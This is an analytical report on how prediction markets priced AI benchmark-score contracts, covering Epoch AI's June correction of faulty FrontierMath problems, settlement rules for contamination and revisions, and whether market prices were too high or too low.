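On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. It believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores after human review. It released the corrected version on 12 June. In Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 problems and removed five, and in Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed seven. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

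Smaller repairs had already changed scores. In January, Epoch AI found a grading error in one Tier 4 problem and a mistake in the wording of another. It regraded old answers to the first and reran the stronger models on the second. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both, which added about four points to its Tier 4 score. Epoch AI also found that a public problem had been printed wrong and that several models had correctly answered the printed version.

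A rough calculation shows how much the June correction could raise scores. Let f be the share of problems so faulty that a correct answer earned no credit. If a model solves faulty and sound problems equally well once Epoch AI has corrected them, then:

new score ≈ old score / (1 − f)

The share f is uncertain because some errors may not have prevented models from earning credit. The table uses two values for f, a third (from the May announcement) and 43% (the share of problems in Tiers 1–3 that Epoch AI corrected or removed).

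| Model | Old score, Tiers 1–3 | Estimate if f is a third | Estimate if f is 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 52.4% | 79% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 57% | 66% |

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondary account, put GPT-5.5 Pro's new score at about 87%, which is between the two estimates. If the method works as well for Gemini 3 Pro, that model would have passed 50% on the corrected problems. With a timely correction, Polymarket's contracts on Gemini 3 reaching 40% and 50% by 31 January 2026 would then have paid YES, and the 60% contract, which Accrue lists as resolved NO, would have been close. The correction came more than four months too late for all of them, and Polymarket is not known to have reopened any.

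### The contracts that closed on 30 June

Polymarket had also opened contracts on GPT and Gemini models for 30 June, so the correction arrived with 18 days left. In mid-May, the two undecided GPT contracts had these prices on Polymarket:

| Date | GPT at least 60% | GPT at least 70% |
|---|---|---|
| About 13 May | 43–50 cents | 31 cents |
| 15 May | 66 cents | 25 cents |
| 17 May | 59 cents | 24 cents |

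The first row comes from individual trades of less than $10, so the rise over the next two days may mean little.

A score of 60% was nearly impossible on the old problems. If a third of them earned no credit, a model had to solve 90% of the rest to score 60% overall, and no model could score 70%. According to Polymarket's description, Epoch AI had also paused leaderboard updates during the review, so a better model released in May might not have been able to appear there until the corrected benchmark came out.

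The price of each contract can be split into two cases:

P(YES) = c × v₂ + (1 − c) × v₁

Here c is the chance that corrected scores appear in time and count, v₂ is the chance that a GPT model reaches the threshold on the corrected problems, and v₁ is the chance that one reaches it on the old ones. For the 60% contract, v₁ was close to 0. The rough calculation above suggests that GPT-5.5 Pro should score about 79% or more on the corrected problems, which would put v₂ close to 1. A price near 60 cents was therefore mostly a forecast of whether Epoch AI would publish corrected scores in time and whether Polymarket would count them under its rules.

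The same reasoning applies to the 70% contract, so the two prices should have been close together, but they were 35 to 41 points apart. Traders seem either to have expected a small correction or not to have worked out how a third of the problems would affect the score. There were few traders to close the gap, as Struct's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 70% on the FrontierMath* lists only 55.

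Prices for Gemini fell as the correction approached. The May figures come from Polymarket's *Google Gemini score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* (2026), and the June figures from Accrue's *Will Google Gemini score at least 60% on the FrontierMath Benchmark?*

| Gemini score of at least | 15 May | 6 June |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 73% |
| 45% | 63% | 46% |
| 50% | 62% | 25% |
| 60% | 54% | 29% |

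By 6 June, the 60% contract cost more than the 50% contract, and nobody was correcting the mismatch. Accrue recorded no trades in the 60% contract in the previous 24 hours and only $348 available to trade against. Buyers offered 23 cents for YES, and sellers wanted about 35.

YES shares in the 45% contract sold for 33 cents around 8 June, according to Struct. Four or five days later, at about the time Epoch AI released the corrected problems, the price rose from 57 cents to 63 and then to 99. Accrue's *Will Google Gemini score at least 45% on the FrontierMath Benchmark?* lists one trader, TerranSupremacy, who had bought about 23 YES shares at 45 cents and sold them at 99. It also lists a trader who had bought 904 NO shares at an average of 46 cents. Unless that trader had already sold them, those shares, which had cost about $417, were now almost worthless.

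The correction is a much better explanation for the jump than a new Gemini model. It raised scores across the board, according to posts by Epoch AI repeated in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The contract traded at 99 cents, so traders were also nearly certain that Polymarket would accept the new version.

Backlist's copy of the posts adds that Epoch AI would publish scores for GPT Pro models "shortly". If GPT-5.5 Pro's 87% was on the leaderboard by 30 June, both GPT contracts should have paid YES, even if OpenAI had released no new model. The 17 May prices would then have Brier scores of 0.17 for the 60% contract and 0.58 for the 70% contract.

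The rules of the GPT contracts favour YES, because they refer to Epoch AI's leaderboard for Tiers 1–3 without naming a version and make no exception for corrections. NO holders still had an argument against paying. When the contracts opened on 29 January, "the FrontierMath Exam" meant the old set of problems, so NO holders had not bet against a high score on repaired problems.

No settlement notice has been found for any of the six contracts that were undecided in mid-May, so none of them can be recorded as resolved. Corrected scores very probably decided the Gemini 45% contract and both GPT contracts. The other three are harder to judge, although Gemini 3 Pro's estimated score would have met the 40% and 50% thresholds.

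### What the contracts say about leaks and revisions

Polymarket's rules for those contracts contain no clause on contamination or revised problems. Manifold's contracts vary, because their creators write the terms.

| Contract | If models have seen the answers | If the test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, best FrontierMath Tier 4 score of 2026 | The judge adjusts or disqualifies the score | A new version counts if it has "comparable difficulty" |
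| Manifold, Claude Sonnet 5 above 85% on SWE-bench Verified | No rule | NO if the test is "renamed or significantly updated" |
| Manifold, top SWE-bench Pro score | No rule | No rule |
| Polymarket, GPT and Gemini on FrontierMath | No rule | No rule |

No benchmark contract is known to have been adjusted or voided under any of these clauses.

The creator of the Sonnet 5 contract added its clause on 23 February, the day OpenAI published its audit, after a trader posted a link to OpenAI's announcement and asked what would happen if the test disappeared or changed. The clause helped NO holders, because even a score above 85% on a repaired version would not pay YES holders. According to Manifold, the automated account that bought YES in March put the risk of losing this way at 10–15%. The clause has had no obvious reason to apply so far, because other organisations still run the test under the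 same name, although OpenAI has stopped reporting it.

Manifold's end-2025 market on SWE-bench Verified had a similar contamination clause, which could have changed the outcome. The accepted result was Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. If the judge had decided that Opus 4.5 solved 31 tasks because of contamination, the number OpenAI found suspicious for GPT-5.2, its score would have dropped by 6.2 points to 74.7%. The result would then have moved from the 75–85% range, which traders had priced at 59% in October, to a range they had priced at 3%. Nobody has shown that Opus 4.5 gained that much from contamination, and OpenAI published its evidence almost eight weeks after the year ended.

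Manifold's 2026 market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* will test both of its clauses when it closes in December. The first clause covers scores if there is "evidence of training contamination leading to substantially increased performance". OpenAI's access to 28 of the old problems and their solutions does not meet that standard by itself, and GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on those problems than on the rest.

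The revision clause leaves more room for argument. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. Traders who bet on high scores can say that the difficulty is comparable because a corrected problem requires the same mathematics as before. Their opponents can reply that a model could hardly have scored above 62% on the old set if all 19 faults blocked credit. They can add that Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on the new set by 14 June, according to Digital Applied. Fable 5 was a new model, so the correction accounts for only part of that rise.

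The first argument is stronger, because a question that marks the right answer wrong is faulty rather than difficult. If Eli Lifland, who judges the market, accepts the new version, the top range should pay on GPT-6 Astra's score. If he rejects it, scores on the old problems count. The best known is 48%, which Polymarket's description credits to a system Google DeepMind built around Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 40–50% range, which cost 8 cents, would then pay if that system stayed within the market's cost limit.

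## Taken together, were prices more often too low or too high?

Prices on benchmark contracts were more often too high than too low. Twelve threshold contracts have both a known outcome and a price from well before the deadline. Those prices implied that about four would resolve YES, and only two did. But nearly all of this evidence comes from 2025, and the twelve contracts depend on only a few separate events.

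### Which contracts count

A single yes-or-no contract is weak evidence of whether prices were generally too high or too low, because any price above zero was too high if the contract resolved NO, and any price below 100% was too low if it resolved YES. Counting the contracts priced too high and too low would therefore only count the NO and YES outcomes. Adding up the prices is more useful, because the sum is the number of YES outcomes traders expected, which can be compared with the number that occurred.

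The table includes a contract only if its deadline has passed, its final score is known, and a price is available from a known date at least 30 days before the deadline. If there are several such prices, the table uses the earliest. It leaves out thresholds that a model had passed by the date of that price, such as 10% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in May 2025. Metaculus forecasts count as prices. The error column is the price minus the outcome, in percentage points, so a positive number means the price was too high.

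| Venue | Test and threshold | Deadline | Dated price | Outcome | Error | Settlement seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | FrontierMath, 30% | End of 2025 | 89%, 18 Jan 2025 | YES | −11 | Reported by traders |
| Metaculus | FrontierMath, 40% | 15 May 2025 | 18%, 15 Mar 2025 | NO | +18 | Yes |
| Manifold | FrontierMath, above 80% | End of 2025 | 31%, 5 Mar 2025 | NO | +31 | Yes |
| Manifold | FrontierMath, 80% (market on the year) | End of 2025 | 16%, 12 Jul 2025 | NO | +16 | No |
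| Manifold | HLE, above 25% | End of 2025 | 93%, 25 May 2025 | YES | −7 | No |
| Manifold | HLE, above 50% | End of 2025 | 55%, 25 May 2025 | NO | +55 | No |
| Manifold | HLE, above 75% | End of 2025 | 18%, 25 May 2025 | NO | +18 | No |
| Manifold | HLE, above 90% | End of 2025 | 6%, 25 May 2025 | NO | +6 | No |
| Manifold | HLE, 85% | End of 2025 | 26%, 16 Apr 2025 | NO | +26 | No |
| Polymarket | HLE, Gemini at 55% | 30 Jun 2026 | 27%, 16 May 2026 | NO | +27 | No |
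| Polymarket | HLE, Gemini at 60% | 30 Jun 2026 | 6%, 16 May 2026 | NO | +6 | No |
| Polymarket | HLE, Claude at 55% | 30 Jun 2026 | 4%, 16 May 2026 | NO | +4 | No |

Of the twelve contracts, only the two marked "Yes" are strictly resolved. Both resolved NO, and they had an average price of 24.5% and a mean Brier score of 0.064. For the other ten, the outcome follows from the final score, but the payout is unconfirmed.

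Across all twelve contracts, the prices implied 3.9 YES outcomes, but only two occurred, so prices were about 16 percentage points too high on average. They still contained information, since their mean Brier score was 0.055, better than the 0.17 from forecasting 0% for every contract. Almost half of the total error comes from the contract on a score above 50% on HLE.

Bucket markets and numerical forecasts give a median, which can be too high or too low. The next table uses the same date rule, and every row has a deadline at the end of 2025.

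| Venue | Test | Date of forecast | Median | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | SWE-bench Verified | 21 Dec 2024 | 79.8% | 80.9% | −1 |
| Manifold | RE-Bench | 10 Jan 2025 | 1.28 | 1.13 | +0.15 |
| Manifold | FrontierMath | 12 Feb 2025 | 56% | 40.7% | +15 |
| Manifold | SWE-bench Verified | 12 Feb 2025 | 86% | 80.9% | +5 |
| Manifold | Cybench | Mid-Feb 2025 | 81% | 82% | −1 |
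| Metaculus, student group | SWE-bench Verified | Mid-Feb 2025 | 94.2% | 80.9% | +13 |
| Metaculus | FrontierMath | 22 Feb 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% | +25 |
| Manifold | HLE | 24 May 2025 | 44% | 37.5% | +6 |

Six medians were too high, and two were too low by about a point each. The Manifold prices from February come from the discontinued cash versions. According to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, the cash version settled only partially. It therefore has no outcome of its own, so the table compares its prices with the final score.

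Traders' early prices in the table's five Manifold bucket markets were no more accurate than equal probabilities on every range, with both averaging a ranked probability score of 0.11. However, whoever chose the ranges had already put some knowledge into them.

The error was in the opposite direction on one question, which was about a date instead of a score. Metaculus forecasters expected models to reach 75% on SWE-bench Verified almost seven weeks later than they did. They expected models to reach 90% too early, but that forecast has no exact date.

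### Counts by test, year and time left

| Test | YES outcomes expected | YES outcomes | Medians too high | Medians too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | – | 2 | 1 |
| Cybench and RE-Bench | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| All | 3.9 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The nine threshold contracts with deadlines in 2025 had a mean Brier score of 0.064. Their prices implied 3.5 YES outcomes, and two occurred. The three contracts with 2026 deadlines had a mean score of 0.026. Their prices implied only 0.4 YES outcomes and none occurred, which is almost no evidence for or against bias.

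Seven of the threshold prices date from more than six months before the deadline. Together they implied 3.2 YES outcomes, and two occurred. The five later prices implied 0.7 YES outcomes, and none occurred. Later medians are available for three markets. The August 2025 median for Humanity's Last Exam was 16 points too high, the October median for SWE-bench Verified was about two points too high, and the October median for FrontierMath was at least six points too low.

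The tables contain little data from before 2025. Metaculus' median for the best SWE-bench score of 2024 probably dates from the last day of that year, so it fails the date rule. Manifold's contract on a 50% score that year resolved NO, but it has no usable earlier price. The tables have no rows for MATH, GPQA or ARC-AGI, so we can't tell from them how traders priced those benchmarks in 2023 and 2024. In earlier contests without trading, forecasts of MATH scores were far too low. Three Metaculus forecasters were 20 points too low on OSWorld, but their forecast also lacks an exact date.

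This comparison leaves out several contracts from the three main sections because they lack a dated price. They include Manifold's two yes-or-no contracts on a 30% score on FrontierMath, which resolved YES, and Polymarket's contract on Gemini 3 reaching 60%, which an aggregator lists as resolved NO.

An aggregator's status label can also mislead. Orrery's *Will any xAI Grok model score at least 25% on the FrontierMath* lists a contract as expired on 28 February 2026, with YES still at 57 cents, and warns readers not to treat that price as the outcome. Polymarket's companion contracts on GPT models show the same February date, but Polymarket's rules for them run to 30 June, so the Grok contract may still have been open. Anyone who relied on the "expired" label and rounded the price up would have recorded an unconfirmed YES.

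### Early 2025 and spring 2026

Forecasts from the first three months of 2025 were mostly too high. Five of the six median forecasts were above the result, and the two largest errors were both on FrontierMath. The threshold prices from those months are less informative. They implied 1.4 YES outcomes, and one occurred.

The misses on FrontierMath came from two venues with different kinds of participants, and AI Digest's respondents who forecast after o3 were also about ten points too high, so the misses are less likely to be an accident of one small market. But all of these groups had just seen the same surprising result and were forecasting the same year-end score. If OpenAI had published a score ten points higher in December, most of the apparent optimism about FrontierMath would have disappeared.

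The claim that FrontierMath prices were too low in 2026 can't be tested yet, because no contract with a usable price has a confirmed settlement. Manifold has two contracts on scores above 80% and above 85% before 2027, and Polymarket has two on a GPT model reaching 60% and 70% by the end of June. Their April and mid-May prices together implied 1.7 YES outcomes, but all four may resolve YES. If they do, the prices were much too low, though the correction of the faulty problems in June would be a large part of the reason in each case.

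In the same spring, traders were too optimistic about scores on Humanity's Last Exam. None of the three Polymarket contracts on a 55% or 60% score resolved Yes, and at most one of the three on 50% could have. Traders therefore underestimated AI on only one of the two tests in 2026.

Traders may have relied too much on the recent pace of progress. FrontierMath prices were too high after o3's jump and too low in October 2025, after the record had hardly moved for months. On Humanity's Last Exam, the median forecast rose to 53% in the weeks after xAI claimed a large gain, but the result was 37.5%. SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern less well, since five Metaculus forecasters were almost exactly right the day after OpenAI announced o3, and Manifold's prices were still slightly too high after a slow year.

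### Why the count overstates the evidence

If the twelve threshold prices were accurate and the contracts unrelated, two or fewer would still resolve YES about 13% of the time. The low number of YES outcomes is therefore suggestive at best of prices being too high, and the evidence is weaker still because the contracts are closely related.

Two of the FrontierMath rows concern essentially the same event, a score of 80% in 2025. Five of the Humanity's Last Exam rows depend on one year-end score, and the three from 2026 depend on one leaderboard on one day. The ten NO outcomes can be reduced to four questions, each represented by its most useful price:

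| Question | Price of YES | Chance of NO |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath at 40% by May 2025? | 18% | 82% |
| FrontierMath above 80% in 2025? | 31% | 69% |
| Humanity's Last Exam above 50% in 2025? | 55% | 45% |
| Gemini at 55% on Humanity's Last Exam by June 2026? | 27% | 73% |

If these four were independent, the chance that all of them came out NO would be:

0.82 × 0.69 × 0.45 × 0.73 = 0.19

If prices were accurate, this result would therefore occur about one time in five. The actual chance is higher, because the outcomes depend on some of the same causes. A company that had reached 80% on FrontierMath in 2025 would probably also have done well on Humanity's Last Exam.

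A standard formula shows how fast shared causes reduce the evidence. If the errors on n contracts vary by similar amounts and each pair has the same correlation r, the contracts are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 12 contracts are equivalent to 3.75 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.8. Adding more thresholds on the same test would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.5 a hundred contracts would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

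The contracts are also linked because the same model release often decided several of them. OpenAI's score for o3-mini alone decided two yes-or-no contracts and a bucket market on Manifold, and Gemini 3 Pro's results decided sets of Polymarket contracts on two tests.

Polymarket's combined bet on Google for January 2026 paid only if Google took first place in a chatbot ranking and scored 40% on each of two tests. These three conditions were linked, so a trader could not price the bet correctly by multiplying their separate probabilities.

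Suppose there was a 40% chance that Google had a much stronger version of Gemini 3 ready in time. With it, each condition had a 90% chance of being met, and without it, a 20% chance. (These numbers are invented.) Each condition then has the same overall chance:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

Multiplying gives 0.48³ = 0.11. The correct calculation treats the two cases separately:

0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.2³ = 0.30

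A trader who multiplied the three probabilities of 48% would have sold YES on the combination at 11 cents when it was worth 30. If nothing is known about how the events are linked, the combination could be worth anything from 0 to 48 cents. The upper limit is 48 because the combination can't be more likely than its least likely part.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on one test and 38% on the other, so both conditions failed by similar margins. They were still not perfectly linked, because Scale AI and Epoch AI decide separately when to test a model, and a rival's release could have cost Google first place in the ranking without changing either score.

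Struct lists the last YES trades for the combined bet at 0.6 to 2.1 cents, while YES on the 40% contract for Humanity's Last Exam last sold for about 0.1 cents. If those trades happened on the same days, the combined bet cost more than one of its parts. Buyers may have hoped that its looser wording would let Google's own claim of 41% count. The YES trades were also for no more than a dollar each.

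Combined bets can be overpriced even when their parts are unrelated. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, analysed 23 million trades in sports contracts on Kalshi. Bets combining different games cost more than the product of the individual prices, and the excess grew with the number of games. Separate games have little influence on each other, so a markup explains the excess better than correlation does. The parts of the Gemini contract may have been correlated, so a price above the product could have been correct.

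### How selection and trading distort the count

#### Thresholds chosen after a surprise

Manifold's policy was to draw new ranges whenever AI exceeded expectations, so new markets on high scores appeared just after unusually fast progress. No similar policy created markets on low scores after slow months. If traders expected the fast progress to continue each time, this policy would have led to more prices that were too high than a fixed schedule of contracts would.

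#### YES can settle early

A threshold contract can resolve YES as soon as a model passes the threshold, but it can resolve NO only at the deadline. In March 2025, every settled Manifold contract on FrontierMath scores for that year had resolved YES, because all of them were for the 30% threshold. The contract for the 80% threshold, then priced at 31%, stayed open for another ten months before resolving NO. A count of settled contracts in March would have suggested that prices had been too low, but a count in January 2026 would have included the NO.

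Counting 2026 contracts now would create the same problem. A GPT model passed 50% on FrontierMath in the spring, and Struct lists YES on the contract for that result at 99.9 cents, about two months before the deadline. Contracts on thresholds that no model has reached remain open. The tables therefore include only contracts whose deadline has passed, even if others have already paid out.

The result also depends on whether a study counts time back from the deadline or from the settlement. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* takes one of its prices three days before resolution. For Manifold's 30% contract, that was 28 January 2025, before anyone had seen o3-mini's score. For the 80% contract, it was 29 December, when NO was almost certain. This rule records the price of a surprising YES before the news and of an unsurprising NO after it, which makes prices look too low.

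#### Thin trading

The price of Manifold's 80% contract fell from 31% on 5 March 2025 to 20% on 4 April, while total trading rose by only about an eighth. Using the later price would lower the Brier score from 0.10 to 0.04. The number of traders rose from 67 to 84 between those dates, and the contract's final page lists 115.

Prices in smaller markets can give a chance to events that are already impossible. On 9 May 2026, Manifold's *Before what year will Al achieve 85% or higher score*, which had 11 traders, still showed a 4% chance that AI had reached 85% on FrontierMath before 1 January 2026, although that date had passed four months earlier without it happening. The market showed another 17% chance of it happening during 2026, for a total of 21% before 2027. Three weeks earlier, the larger Manifold contract on nearly the same event had stood at 35%.

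Leftover prices of this kind make unlikely outcomes look overpriced, but they account for little of the overall error. Prices exceeded outcomes by 189 points in total, and the three threshold prices of 6% or less contributed only 16 of those points.

#### Money tied up until settlement

A formula shows how far the wait for a NO payout can distort a price. Let q be the chance of YES, r the yearly return a trader could earn elsewhere and t the wait in years. The most she should pay for NO is:

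(1 − q) / (1 + r × t)

On 5 March 2025, the 80% contract had 0.82 years left and YES traded at 31 cents. If the true chance was 5% and other investments paid 4% a year, NO was worth up to 92 cents to a trader, which puts YES at 8 cents instead of 5. Buying NO at 69 cents would have given her an expected return of about 38% in ten months. The wait for payout can explain a few points of error on a long contract, but far fewer than the 26 points here.

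#### Play money

There is no evidence here that play money caused the high prices. Traders using cash also priced too high. On Manifold they were 15 points too high on FrontierMath in February 2025, and on Polymarket they paid 27 cents for a contract on Gemini reaching 55% on Humanity's Last Exam. Play-money traders were too low on FrontierMath in October. A proper test would compare prices for the same contract in both currencies on the same day.

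### What studies of whole venues add

Large studies can measure calibration far more precisely than a sample of twelve contracts allows, but none of the studies below is known to give a separate result for AI benchmarks.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzed 292 million trades in 327,000 yes-or-no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, four components explained 87.3% of the variation in calibration: the time left, the subject, the interaction between these two, and trade size. The main pattern was underconfidence, meaning prices were too close to 50%. If benchmark contracts had the same bias, low-priced ones would pay out less often than their prices implied. That would fit the threshold table, where most prices were under 50%, but Le's figures are for other subjects and can't establish that benchmark contracts had this bias.

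*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis, covers 188,509 resolved Polymarket contracts on several subjects, with nearly 1.9 million daily prices from various times before settlement. The Manifold study cited above leaves out about a third of markets because they lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. The smallest benchmark markets would have passed that filter, since even Manifold's RE-Bench market had four traders.

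Averages over a whole venue can hide large differences. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) examines whether unlikely outcomes are priced too high and likely ones too low, and how this changes as a day's temperature reading approaches. According to the paper, errors at the two ends can move in opposite directions and cancel out in an average. Moshrefi similarly found that sports prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but not close to the end. Good average calibration across Polymarket would therefore be weak evidence that FrontierMath contracts are priced accurately six months before a deadline.

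People also disagree about how to measure accuracy. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* describes a Vanderbilt study of political contracts on three venues in the last five weeks of the 2024 US election campaign. The researchers used Brier scores and a similar measure called log loss. Jack Such, who leads media relations for Kalshi, objected that accuracy should mean calibration.

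Kalshi's test applies only roughly to the threshold table. Six contracts cost between 16 and 31 cents, and their prices implied 1.4 YES outcomes, but none resolved YES. If the contracts were unrelated and accurately priced, this would happen about 21% of the time, so the table can't show poor calibration by this measure either.

### Without the laboratories' own scores

Laboratories usually report higher scores than independent testers do. Leaving out the laboratories' figures lowers the results, so it can make prices look more optimistic but not less.

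None of the threshold outcomes changes, because Gemini 3 Pro passed 30% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own run before the end of 2025, and the scores for Humanity's Last Exam already come from Scale AI.

Among the medians, the FrontierMath result falls from 40.7% to 38% if Gemini 3 Pro's score replaces the figure AI Digest accepted. The SWE-bench Verified result falls from 80.9% to 76.4% with Vals AI's measurement.

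| Forecast | Original error | Error on independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, FrontierMath | +25 | +28 |
| Manifold, FrontierMath | +15 | +18 |
| Student group, SWE-bench Verified | +13 | +18 |
| Manifold, SWE-bench Verified | +5 | +10 |
| Manifold, Humanity's Last Exam | +6 | +6 |
| Metaculus, SWE-bench Verified | −1 | +3 |

Cybench and RE-Bench have no known independent scores, so the recount excludes them, and all six remaining medians are too high. The recount is somewhat unfair to traders, because their markets' rules didn't require independent tests and Vals AI used a minimal scaffold.

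Accepting every laboratory claim would improve the traders' record most on Humanity's Last Exam. The May median of 44% was six points too high, but it would be only 0.4 points too low if xAI's claimed 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy were counted. Five medians would then be too high and three, including this one, too low.
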